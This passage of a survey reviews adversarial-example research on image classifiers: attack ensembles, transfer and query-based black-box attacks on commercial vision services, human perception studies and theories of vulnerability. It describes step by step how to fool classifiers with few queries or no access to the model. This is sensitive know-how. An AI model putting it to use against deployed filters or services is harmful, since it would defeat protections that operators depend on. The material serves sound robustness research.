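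Scionis and colleagues built their ensembles on this observation. They assembled each one step by step from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, each time adding the run that raised the index most per query. They used 17 defended networks to choose the ensembles and 13 others to test them, with 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet for each network. The ensembles used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. To compare AutoAttack on the same terms, they ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines, so its index is somewhat approximate.

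With 12,000 queries, the new ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's index on 12 of the 13 test networks under the L2 norm and on 10 of 13 under L-infinity. At the single budgets that AutoAttack normally uses, the ensembles did at least as well on all 13 networks under L2 and lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. The largest gain was on an ImageNet network whose robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average, and the ensembles matched or beat it on only 5 networks. These results suggest that years of work on L-infinity attacks have left little room for these methods to improve on them, while published L2 figures for some networks are still several points too high.

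The curves also show how much a ranking depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at a range of L2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. A claim that one network is more robust than another must therefore specify the budget, unless the first network's curve is higher at every budget.

Since more searching can only lower a curve, they propose that testers save computation by rejecting a new network at once if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established network's curve after 12,000. This rule is sound for ranking networks under their test. It does not show which network is truly more robust, because the established network's curve is also only an upper bound, and a different attack might lower it further.

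The frontier's quality depends on the pool of attacks, and this pool contains only attacks that use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fairly test networks whose gradients are misleading or missing. On the CIFAR-10 network where FAB found nothing, the most effective of AutoAttack's four parts was the one that never computes a gradient.

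## Attack experiments using only a classifier's outputs or a substitute model

A company that runs a classifier on its own servers usually keeps the network private and returns only scores or labels. An attacker cannot compute that network's gradient, but can compute gradients on a different network and hope that the resulting adversarial examples also work on the target. The attacker can also submit images and learn from the outputs. Each submission, called a query, takes time, may cost money and may attract attention.

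### Attacking a substitute

An adversarial example transfers if it works on a system other than the one it was made for. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used transfer to attack online services. They uploaded MNIST digits to MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers automatically, and got back a network that they could query but not inspect. The network labelled 94.97% of digits correctly.

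Acting as the attacker, they then had the service label 150 digits and trained a substitute network on the results. They used the substitute's gradient to shift each digit in the direction that changed the output fastest, had the service label the shifted copies, and retrained the substitute. Each round doubled the training set. After six rounds the substitute was only 81.2% accurate, but MetaMind's network mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on the substitute with the fast gradient sign method. When the starting set was 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, it mislabelled 78.72%.

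With 800 queries, the same method caused error rates of 96.19% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. Both were digit classifiers that the researchers had set up in their own accounts, and the changes to the images were plainly visible, with an epsilon of 0.3. The substitute doesn't have to be very accurate. In a test on traffic signs, adversarial examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as those from substitutes with 71% accuracy.

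In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested how well attacks transferred between five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. When untargeted examples were made on one network, the others labelled 5% to 39% of them correctly. Other networks gave targeted examples the attacker's chosen label at most 4% of the time. Liu and colleagues then made examples on four networks at once and tested them on the fifth, which labelled at most 6% of the untargeted examples correctly and gave the chosen label to 11% to 46% of the targeted ones. These perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square size of 17 to 31 steps on the 8-bit scale. Perturbations smaller than two steps fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly.

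More recent attacks transfer much better. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to make adversarial examples from 1,000 photographs, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. They tested these examples on other convolutional networks, such as VGG-16 and Inception-v3, and on transformers, such as ViT and Swin, which process an image as a set of patches.

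| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| L2T, targeted | 100.0% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% |

With momentum, each step keeps part of the previous step's direction. OPS and L2T take more computation because they compute gradients on many transformed copies of the image. The untargeted rates count every wrong label, including any the network would have given the unaltered photograph.

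A classifier's baseline error rate, measured on unaltered images, can be large. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports tests on the labelling services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Their average accuracy was 60.3% on unaltered images and 22.9% on adversarial examples from an attack called GRA. The baseline error rate of about 40% was therefore roughly half the 77% error rate under attack.

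Laboratory tests may also overstate how well these attacks work. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that the usual evaluation assumes prior knowledge that a black-box attacker would not have. Liu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by testing on Clarifai, a commercial service with unknown training data and a different set of labels. Of the targeted examples made on four networks, 76% got labels irrelevant to the picture, but only 18% got labels close to the chosen one. The researchers judged the labels themselves for both figures.

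### Why adversarial examples transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights is also aligned with another's. Liu and colleagues tested this on their ImageNet networks and found that different networks' gradients were almost at right angles.

The networks' decision boundaries were nevertheless similar. Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped each network's labels on a plane through it, with one axis along VGG-16's gradient and the other in a random direction. Each network gave the correct label only in a central region, and the edges of the five regions were close together. All five regions were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. Farther out, the networks gave different labels from one another, and none used more than 21 of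 the 1,000 labels anywhere on the plane. The networks start to mislabel the fish at about the same place but give it different wrong labels, which helps explain why targeted examples transfer so much less often.

Adversarial examples can transfer from a substitute model to its target even when the two models' gradients are nearly perpendicular. For images with 150,528 pixel values, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026. If the gradients had a cosine of 0.05, which is still close to zero, a small step along the substitute's gradient would raise the target's loss about twenty times as much as a typical random step of the same length.

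*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten theories of what the networks have in common. One is that networks trained on the same data rely on the same "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. Another is that transfer depends on similar gradients and a smooth loss. Many of the supporting experiments used large budgets, and half used only undefended targets, so the theories have had few hard tests.

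In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, perturbations made with ten gradient steps fooled ResNet-50 far more often than those made with one step, but transferred less well to every other network in the table. The extra steps seem to have fitted the perturbation to peculiarities of ResNet-50. Averaging over transformed copies probably helps because it favours weaknesses that many networks share.

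The choice of substitute also matters, but studies disagree on whether adversarially trained networks make better ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 architectures and found that examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer significantly better than examples made on ordinary ones. Djilani and colleagues found that robust substitutes lowered the success rate against an undefended target by 35 percentage points on average, but raised it by 6.4 points against robust targets. *Defense That Attacks* allowed perturbations four times as large, which may explain part of the disagreement.

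### Estimating a gradient from scores

If a service returns its confidence in each label, an attacker can calculate the loss and measure its slope. Suppose the loss on the panda photograph is 0.552 after one pixel value rises by 0.01, and 0.548 after the same value falls by 0.01. The slope for that pixel value is about

$$\frac{0.552 - 0.548}{0.02} = 0.2 .$$

This estimate, called a finite difference, takes two queries per pixel value, or 301,056 for the full gradient of a 224 by 224 color image, so a ten-step attack would need about three million. *ZOO* (2017) uses such estimates in place of the gradient in the Carlini-Wagner attack and reports results comparable to the white-box version.

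Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut the cost by changing all the pixel values at once, in random directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$. Their estimate of the gradient of the loss $F$ is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[F(x+\sigma u_i) - F(x-\sigma u_i)\bigr]\, u_i ,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the change. Take an image with only two pixel values, whose true slopes are 0.2 and −0.1. Along the direction (1, 1) the slope is 0.1, which contributes (0.1, 0.1). Along (1, −1) it is 0.3, which contributes (0.3, −0.3). The average is (0.2, −0.1), the true gradient.

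Estimating the gradient from slopes along several directions saves no queries when the image has only two pixel values, since it still takes four. But with a photograph, the attacker can stop after a few dozen directions. The resulting estimate is very noisy, but for small changes it does not point downhill, because each direction gets a weight with the same sign as the slope along it. Projected gradient descent can use this estimate in place of a real gradient.

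Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an epsilon of 0.05, about 13 steps on the 8-bit scale. With all the scores available, the attacks succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the network returned only its top label and that label's score, the attack began with a picture of the target class and gradually moved it towards the original photograph. This version succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries.

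Researchers produced a targeted adversarial example for Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for only some labels. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the image took about 20,000 queries. The perturbation changed pixel values by up to a tenth of their full range.

### Square Attack

An attacker can also do without a gradient estimate. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced the random search of that name, which later became part of AutoAttack. Its L-infinity version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which each colour value moves up or down by the full epsilon. It then picks a random square and sets the perturbation inside it to plus or minus epsilon, with one sign for each colour. The attack keeps the change only if it shrinks the correct label's lead over the next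 label. On a 224 by 224 image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide, and later ones are smaller.

Squares work well because convolutional networks process an image with small square filters. A block of equal changes can fill a whole filter, whereas changes with random signs at scattered pixels partly cancel out. On ResNet-50, a version with scattered changes needed 401 queries on average, compared with 73 for the final attack.

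Andriushchenko and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an epsilon of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Square Attack failed on 0.3% of the images for Inception-v3 and on none for ResNet-50 or VGG-16. The median number of queries was 24 for Inception-v3, 11 for ResNet-50 and 1 for VGG-16, so on VGG-16 the initial stripes were enough for at least half the images. These medians are not comparable with the 11,550 queries that Ilyas and colleagues reported, because their attack had to produce a particular wrong label.

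Random search can beat a white-box attack if the gradient is misleading. On an MNIST network with an L2 budget of 2.5, robust accuracy was 36.0% under projected gradient descent with 100 restarts, but 2.4% under one run of Square Attack, a random search method.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

If a service returns only its top label, most small changes to an image leave the output unchanged, so a finite-difference estimate of the gradient is usually zero. Ilyas and colleagues instead computed a score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the classifier still returned the target label. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images but needed a median of 2.7 million queries.

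*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image that already has a wrong label, such as random noise or a photograph of something else. The attack moves the image in a random direction that keeps it about the same distance from the original photograph, then moves it slightly towards the original. If the label is still wrong, the attack keeps the new image, and otherwise it tries again. The image moves along the boundary between wrong and correct labels and gradually comes to resemble the original.

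HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) replaces the random walk with an estimated direction. It repeats three operations:

1. It halves the interval between the current adversarial image and the original until it has located the boundary. Ten queries narrow the interval by a factor of about a thousand.
2. It adds small random perturbations to the image at the boundary and records which of them give a wrong label. The average of these perturbations, with the sign reversed for those that give the correct label, approximates the direction that leads away from the correct label most directly.
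3. It jumps in that direction and returns to the first operation.

In the two-pixel example, steps from the boundary along (1, 1) and (1, −1) both raise the loss and give a wrong label. An attacker who sees only labels cannot tell that the loss rises three times as fast along (1, −1), so the estimated gradient is (1, 0), whereas scores gave (0.2, −0.1). More samples improve the estimate. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) puts the number of very similar queries needed for label-only attacks at up to tens of thousands.

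### One pattern for many images, and one pixel

All the attacks described so far make a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for a single pattern that changes a network's label on most images. They went through a set of training images, and whenever the current pattern failed on one, they used DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would change that image's label. They added this to the pattern and projected the result back into the perturbation budget. With 10,000 training images and an L-infinity budget of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the patterns changed the label of 78% to 94% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network.

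Building a universal pattern requires full access to some network, but using it requires no queries or further computation. The pattern transfers to other networks, though weakly at small budgets. In experiments by Djilani and colleagues, a universal pattern built on another undefended network changed only 7.1% of an undefended ResNet-50's labels at a budget of 4/255.

The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel to any colour, and the change is often easy to see. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) started with 400 candidates, each a pixel position and a colour. For up to 100 rounds, they combined candidates to produce new ones and kept those that did best according to the network's scores. The search found a pixel that produced at least one wrong label for 68% of CIFAR-10 images but only 16% of ImageNet images. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024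 pixels, so one pixel is a much larger share of the picture than in an ImageNet image.

The table gives results on undefended classifiers. The experiments used different networks and images, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Attack | Access to the target | Queries per image | Perturbation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS transfer (Wang and colleagues) | None | 0 | 16/255 | 91–99%, untargeted |
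| L2T transfer (Wang and colleagues) | None | 0 | 16/255 | 42–94%, targeted |
| Trained substitute, Amazon (Papernot and colleagues) | Labels | 800 in total, for any number of images | 0.3, digits | 96%, untargeted |
| Estimated gradient (Ilyas and colleagues) | All scores | 11,550 (median) | 0.05 | 99%, targeted |
| Same, restricted output (Ilyas and colleagues) | Top label and its score | 49,624 (median) | 0.05 | 94%, targeted |
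| Noise-based score (Ilyas and colleagues) | Top label | 2.7 million (median) | 0.05 | 90%, targeted |
| Square Attack on ResNet-50 (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | All scores | 11 (median) | 0.05 | 100%, untargeted |
| Universal pattern (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | Full, to build the pattern | 0 | 10/255 | 78–94%, untargeted |
| One pixel (Su and colleagues) | All scores | Up to about 40,000 per search | One pixel, any colour | 68% on CIFAR-10, 16% on ImageNet |

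### What a service gains by hiding its model

Keeping a classifier's internals secret does little to protect it if it has no other defense, at least against untargeted attacks. An attacker can often cause errors by using a publicly available model as a substitute, without sending the classifier any test queries. An attacker who can see the classifier's output scores may need only a few dozen queries.

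Withholding the scores makes query attacks more expensive. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial service that charged $2.40 per thousand queries. At that price, their median targeted attack would cost under $30 with full scores and about $6,500 with labels only, though later label-only methods cost much less. A service can also look for long runs of nearly identical images, but Papernot and colleagues point out that attackers could spread their queries over several accounts. This monitoring also can't detect a transfer attack that sends only the finished image.

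Hiding the model from attackers matters more when the classifier is already fairly robust. Djilani and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255. AutoAttack, which had full access to the model, succeeded on 43.8% of images, and Square Attack, which used only the model's output scores, succeeded on 16.1%. None of the ten transfer attacks, which used ordinarily trained substitutes, reached 3%. Better black-box attacks could close some of this gap, and using robust substitutes may be one way to do it. On Swin-L, one of the most robust networks tested, switching to a robust substitute raised the success rate of one transfer attack from 0.5% to 8.2%.

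## Experiments comparing people and networks

Calling a perturbation adversarial assumes that a person would still give the altered image its original label. Most attack experiments did not test this assumption, but psychologists and neuroscientists have since done so. Their results are easy to misread because people can respond to a perturbation in different ways. They may notice that the picture has changed, lean slightly towards another answer, or see a different object. For instance, someone who notices grain on a photograph of a cat can still be certain that it shows a cat.

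### Whether people notice

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether people notice small perturbations, in an appendix to their study of monkey brains, *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*. They showed 50 people two images in a row, for 100 milliseconds each, and asked whether the two were completely identical. For perturbations with an L2 norm of 1, accuracy was 51%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The same people were right 97.4% of the time when the two photographs were obviously different, so they were paying attention.

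The common budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm about twelve times as large as in this test, so the test does not show that typical perturbations are invisible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which researchers showed 330 participants an image perturbed by 8/255 as an example of a highly perturbed picture.

### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

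Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations designed to fool networks also affect people's answers. Their 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". People make some mistakes at this speed even on unaltered photographs, which makes a small effect of the perturbations easier to measure.

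In one experiment, researchers attacked ten networks at once, after putting a layer in front of each that imitated the blur of the human retina. They changed each pixel value by at most 32 steps on the 8-bit scale. People could see changes of this size, but generally gave the picture its original label when they had unlimited time.

More errors could mean only that the perturbation hid part of the animal. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but almost removed its effect on networks. They also asked participants to choose "cat" or "dog" for pictures that showed neither, such as an aeroplane perturbed by 40 steps towards "dog". Participants chose the perturbation's target more often than the 50% expected by chance.

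Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They estimated that the perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control (95% confidence interval), a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66). They also ran the cat and dog test with 50 new participants and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control. They accept that some of the original effect may come from perturbations covering important parts of the image.

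### Small perturbations without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, with about 390 participants in each of three experiments. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat.

The third of these experiments has the best control. Both versions of the picture were perturbed, each towards a different class that was not in it. Participants might be asked which of two versions of an omelette picture looked more like a cat and, in another block of trials, which looked more like a truck. A general preference for the cleaner image could not produce the predicted answer to both questions.

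With a budget of 2 steps, participants gave the predicted answer on 52% of trials, where chance was 50% (d = 0.18). A network that was not used to make the perturbations gave it on 85.3%. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were random guesses between the two answers, it would have determined about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's. The human bias grew with the budget but stayed small. Averaged over all four budgets, it was 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two.

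When participants labelled single images, they made few errors even at 16 steps. The perturbations therefore influenced how people compared near-identical pictures but not what they thought the pictures showed.

### Guessing the network's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported much closer agreement between people and networks, but asked a different question. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments, most of which asked participants to guess the label a machine had given an image. Many of the images were abstract patterns rather than altered photographs, such as a golden blob that a network had labelled "bagel". Participants chose the network's label 74% of the time when the only other option was a random label. When there were 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

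Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that the 88% figure is misleading. Chance in that experiment was one match in 48 images, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing with the network. By the same measure, about 45% of participants guessing without seeing the images would have counted as agreeing. Average agreement was 10%, against 2% expected by chance. For handwritten digits altered to fool a network, it was 16%, against 11% expected by chance.

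Agreement also depended on which other labels were offered. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the abstract images and gave participants four labels to choose from for each. Participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the alternatives shared visible features with the image. Chance was 25%. For example, the network classified a fluorescent orange curve as a "volcano" with over 99% confidence, even though the alternatives given to participants, "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", were also available to it. This suggests that people mostly used colour and shape to rule out unsuitable labels, although a few images, such as one of a chain-link fence, did look like their label.

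Zhou and Firestone distinguished between looking *like* a bagel and looking *to be* one, and doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda image. Their experiments show that people can often spot a resemblance, but provide little evidence about faint perturbations of photographs.

### Changing what people report

The best evidence that a perturbation can make people report a different object comes from experiments using adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to perturb photographs of animals, then showed each perturbed photograph for 200 milliseconds to people who chose among nine categories. With an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers did not match the original category. When the perturbation was designed to evoke a particular category, people chose that category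 about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance.

Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, and the same was true of blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

| Experiment | Participants | Viewing time | Perturbation | Result | Chance or control | Response tested |
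|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 50 | 100 ms per image | L2 norm of 1 | 51% correct | 50% | Noticing |
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 | 63–71 ms | 32 steps | 4–9 points more errors | Upside-down perturbation | Shift in choices |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | 389 | Unlimited | 2 steps | 52% chose the predicted image | 50% | Shift in choices |
| Zhou and Firestone, 48 labels | 161 | Until response | Abstract patterns | 10% matched the network | 2% | Resemblance |
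| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 | 200 ms | L2 norm of 30 | 60% chose the target | 11% | Object reported |

A norm of 30, or a typical change of about 20 steps per value, is not small by the standards of attack research. But people began choosing the target category more than 10% of the time at a norm of about 9, or 6 steps per value.

Guo and colleagues had already warned that with norms above 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting in another object. According to the figures in the 2023 study, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by a norm of about 130, so a budget of 30 is enough to replace 5% of one photograph with part of another, a square about 52 pixels wide. Someone who reports a dog in such an image may be right, because the image may now contain one. Blending failed, so the size of the change was not enough by itself, but the original label may still have become incorrect. Participants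 reported which object they saw but did not rate how sure they were.

Adversarial training does not necessarily make a network categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two adversarially trained networks gave conflicting labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. For each of the four networks tested, the network's label matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made to target it, which is about chance. The majority vote of other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

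Those four network scores had to average 50%, because every human answer agreed with exactly one of the two conflicting networks. The informative result is that no network did much better than the others. A fairer test used 17 adversarially trained networks that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between pairs of participants.

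### Recordings from the visual cortex

In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. Each site picked up signals from several nearby neurons. Over six days, they fitted an adversarially trained network to predict the responses, used it to design perturbations, showed the perturbed images to the monkey and refitted the network.

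For perturbations of the same size, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, relative to their normal range of responses, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. At one site that responded weakly to dogs, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2.5 was enough to make the response to a dog photograph as strong as the response to the site's preferred kind of image. The average norm needed for such a change was 4.0.

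The sensitivity of single neural sites seems hard to reconcile with how stable human vision appears to be. Guo and colleagues suggested that either recognition is less robust than it looks, or the brain corrects errors by combining many neurons. The later experiment with nine animal categories supports the first explanation when the perturbation budget is large. When the budget is small, the measured bias in people and the sensitivity of single sites could both be real, because a change at one site need not change the final judgement.

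Follow-up work on three macaques points to the same conclusion. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) changed images slightly to raise activity at chosen neural sites while leaving neighbouring ones mostly unchanged. In three examples, the average increase was at least as large as the site's full normal range. The changes looked nearly imperceptible to the researchers, who suggest that many patterns of brain activity may accompany the same perception. They did not test what the monkeys, or people, perceived.

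### Unequal conditions

The brief exposures in the 2018 experiment left little time for feedback between brain areas, and the networks under attack had no such feedback. Elsayed and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why people with more time were generally not fooled. Feedback might make people more robust, or people might be vulnerable to perturbations that attacks on these networks could not produce. The 2023 results favour the second explanation, at least for large perturbations. The 2023 perturbations were limited to an L2 norm of 30, while those from 2018 could reach 48.7, yet the 2023 perturbations had a much stronger effect even when people saw the images for 800 milliseconds.

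The eye also sees less detail away from the centre of gaze and moves several times a second, whereas a classifier usually processes one fixed grid of exact numbers. Zhou and Firestone argue that failing to see a very faint pattern may therefore reveal more about eyesight than about how people recognise objects. This argument is reasonable for the panda image, but it cannot explain why people disagree with networks about patterns they can see clearly.

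The 2025 macaque study imitated eye movements by showing a sequence of crops from each scene, and the effect on neurons was almost as strong as in the standard set-up. Because each crop had its own perturbation and the monkeys kept their gaze still, the result does not show that one fixed perturbation to a photograph would keep working as a viewer looks around it.

Forced-choice experiments can measure small biases, but they can also make those biases look like changes in perception. A participant who has to say which of two omelette images is more cat-like will pick one, even if neither looks like a cat. Classifiers usually have no "none of these" option either, but a person's choice can be a guess about resemblance, and the experimenter needs a free description or a confidence rating to tell whether it is.

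The comparison is unequal mainly because nobody can compute gradients for a human brain. Experimenters can attack a network directly, but every perturbation they show a person has to transfer from a model. Comparing people with a second network that receives the same transferred images removes part of the advantage this gives people. In such a comparison, Gaziv and colleagues found that disrupting people's responses took a perturbation about twice as large as disrupting an adversarially trained network's to the same degree. Ordinary networks were far more fragile than either.

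The experiments so far give only a lower bound on how sensitive people are, because better models could reveal larger effects. In the macaque experiment, the response to perturbations with a norm of 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days as the model improved. Fitting models to individuals might also help. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), tuning a network to individual participants improved its predictions of their choices by about 2% on natural images, so an attack designed for one person might work better than one designed for an average viewer.

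## Theories of why small changes alter the output

A theory of adversarial examples has to explain why a chosen perturbation causes errors when much larger random noise does not. Ideally it would also explain why the same perturbation often causes errors in a separately trained network, and why people are mostly unaffected. Researchers have proposed causes in the arithmetic of networks, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the training data and the way networks store what they learn. Several of these explanations could be true at once, so the most useful experiments are those where the explanations predict different results.

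### Local linearity

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes adversarial examples to linearity. As described earlier, the worst-case shift of a linear score grows with the number of pixel values. The paper argues that deep networks also behave almost linearly near any given image, because designers choose components that are easy to train and those components are close to linear. If so, a tiny change to every pixel can shift a deep network's score by a large amount.

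The main evidence for the linearity explanation was that the fast gradient sign method worked on many different networks. Goodfellow and colleagues left open the possibility that deep networks could be robust. Unlike a linear classifier, a large enough network can represent a function that stays flat around each training image, but ordinary training does not require it to learn one.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the shift to the score need not change. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size to tell 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The L2 norm of the change needed to make the classifier misclassify 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the typical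 change per pixel stayed at about 0.16 of the full range, so the classifier was no more fragile with about 50 times as many pixels.

They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image had random noise in its left half, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise. An attacker who followed the classifier's gradient had to turn the black half grey and then white, and by then a person would change the label too.

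After these tests, the linear account still explains why chosen perturbations have so much more effect than random ones, but not why the perturbation that crosses the boundary is so small compared with the real differences between classes. Local linearity also has a limited range. In the transfer benchmark described earlier, ten gradient steps fooled ResNet-50 about twice as often as one step, so the gradient must change direction within the perturbation budget.

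In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the curvature of the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. In adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy rose until the maximum second derivative reached about 4 to 10, then fell. This suggests that too little curvature is not the whole problem, since more curvature would then have kept helping. But it is only a loose test of the linear account, because a neuron's curvature is not the curvature of the whole network and they trained each setting only once.

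### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin proposed a different explanation, that training constrains the classifier only within the thin region that photographs occupy in the space of all possible images. The boundary between two classes can therefore separate the photographs correctly but be tilted so far that it passes close to all of them, and a small change can then move a photograph across it.

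Suppose images have two features. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The second is unrelated to the class and has a standard deviation of only 0.01. A classifier that uses only the first feature has its boundary at a distance of 1 from every typical image. If the classifier also adds 20 times the second feature to its score, the score typically shifts by only 0.2, so the classifier still labels almost every image correctly. But the distance to the boundary falls to $1/\sqrt{1+20^2}$, or about 0.05. An attacker can then change the label by moving the second feature about five standard deviations, which almost never happens by chance.

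Tanay and Griffin found that the tilt of a linear classifier's boundary depended on the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. With weak regularisation, the boundary tilted to fit chance patterns in the training set. Strengthening the penalty moved it towards the boundary produced by comparing an image with the average of each class. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions in which the data vary little. The theory is weaker for deep classifiers, whose boundaries curve and have no single angle to measure. Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported that generic regularisation did not make deep networks much less vulnerable.

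### Geometry in high dimensions

Some theorems apply to every classifier, however it was trained. They rely on the fact that in high-dimensional spaces, if a set takes up a small but fixed share of the space, almost every point outside the set is close to it.

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search still found misclassified points on the spheres, close to correctly classified ones.

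Their theorem explains why this can happen. If a classifier mislabels a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about $z/\sqrt{n}$, however the errors are arranged. Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. For an error rate of one in ten million, $z$ is 5.2, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.23, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

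The theorem applies only when the data are spread evenly over a sphere and the classifier makes some errors. A classifier that measures the distance from the centre labels both spheres perfectly, so the theorem does not make vulnerability inevitable.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, allowed other distributions inside the cube of possible images, where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. They assumed that each class has a probability density with a maximum $U$, where a density of 1 means an even spread over the cube. For any class whose label covers at most half of the cube, a random image from that class is either mislabelled or within an L2 distance $\epsilon$ of an image with another label, with probability at least

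$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

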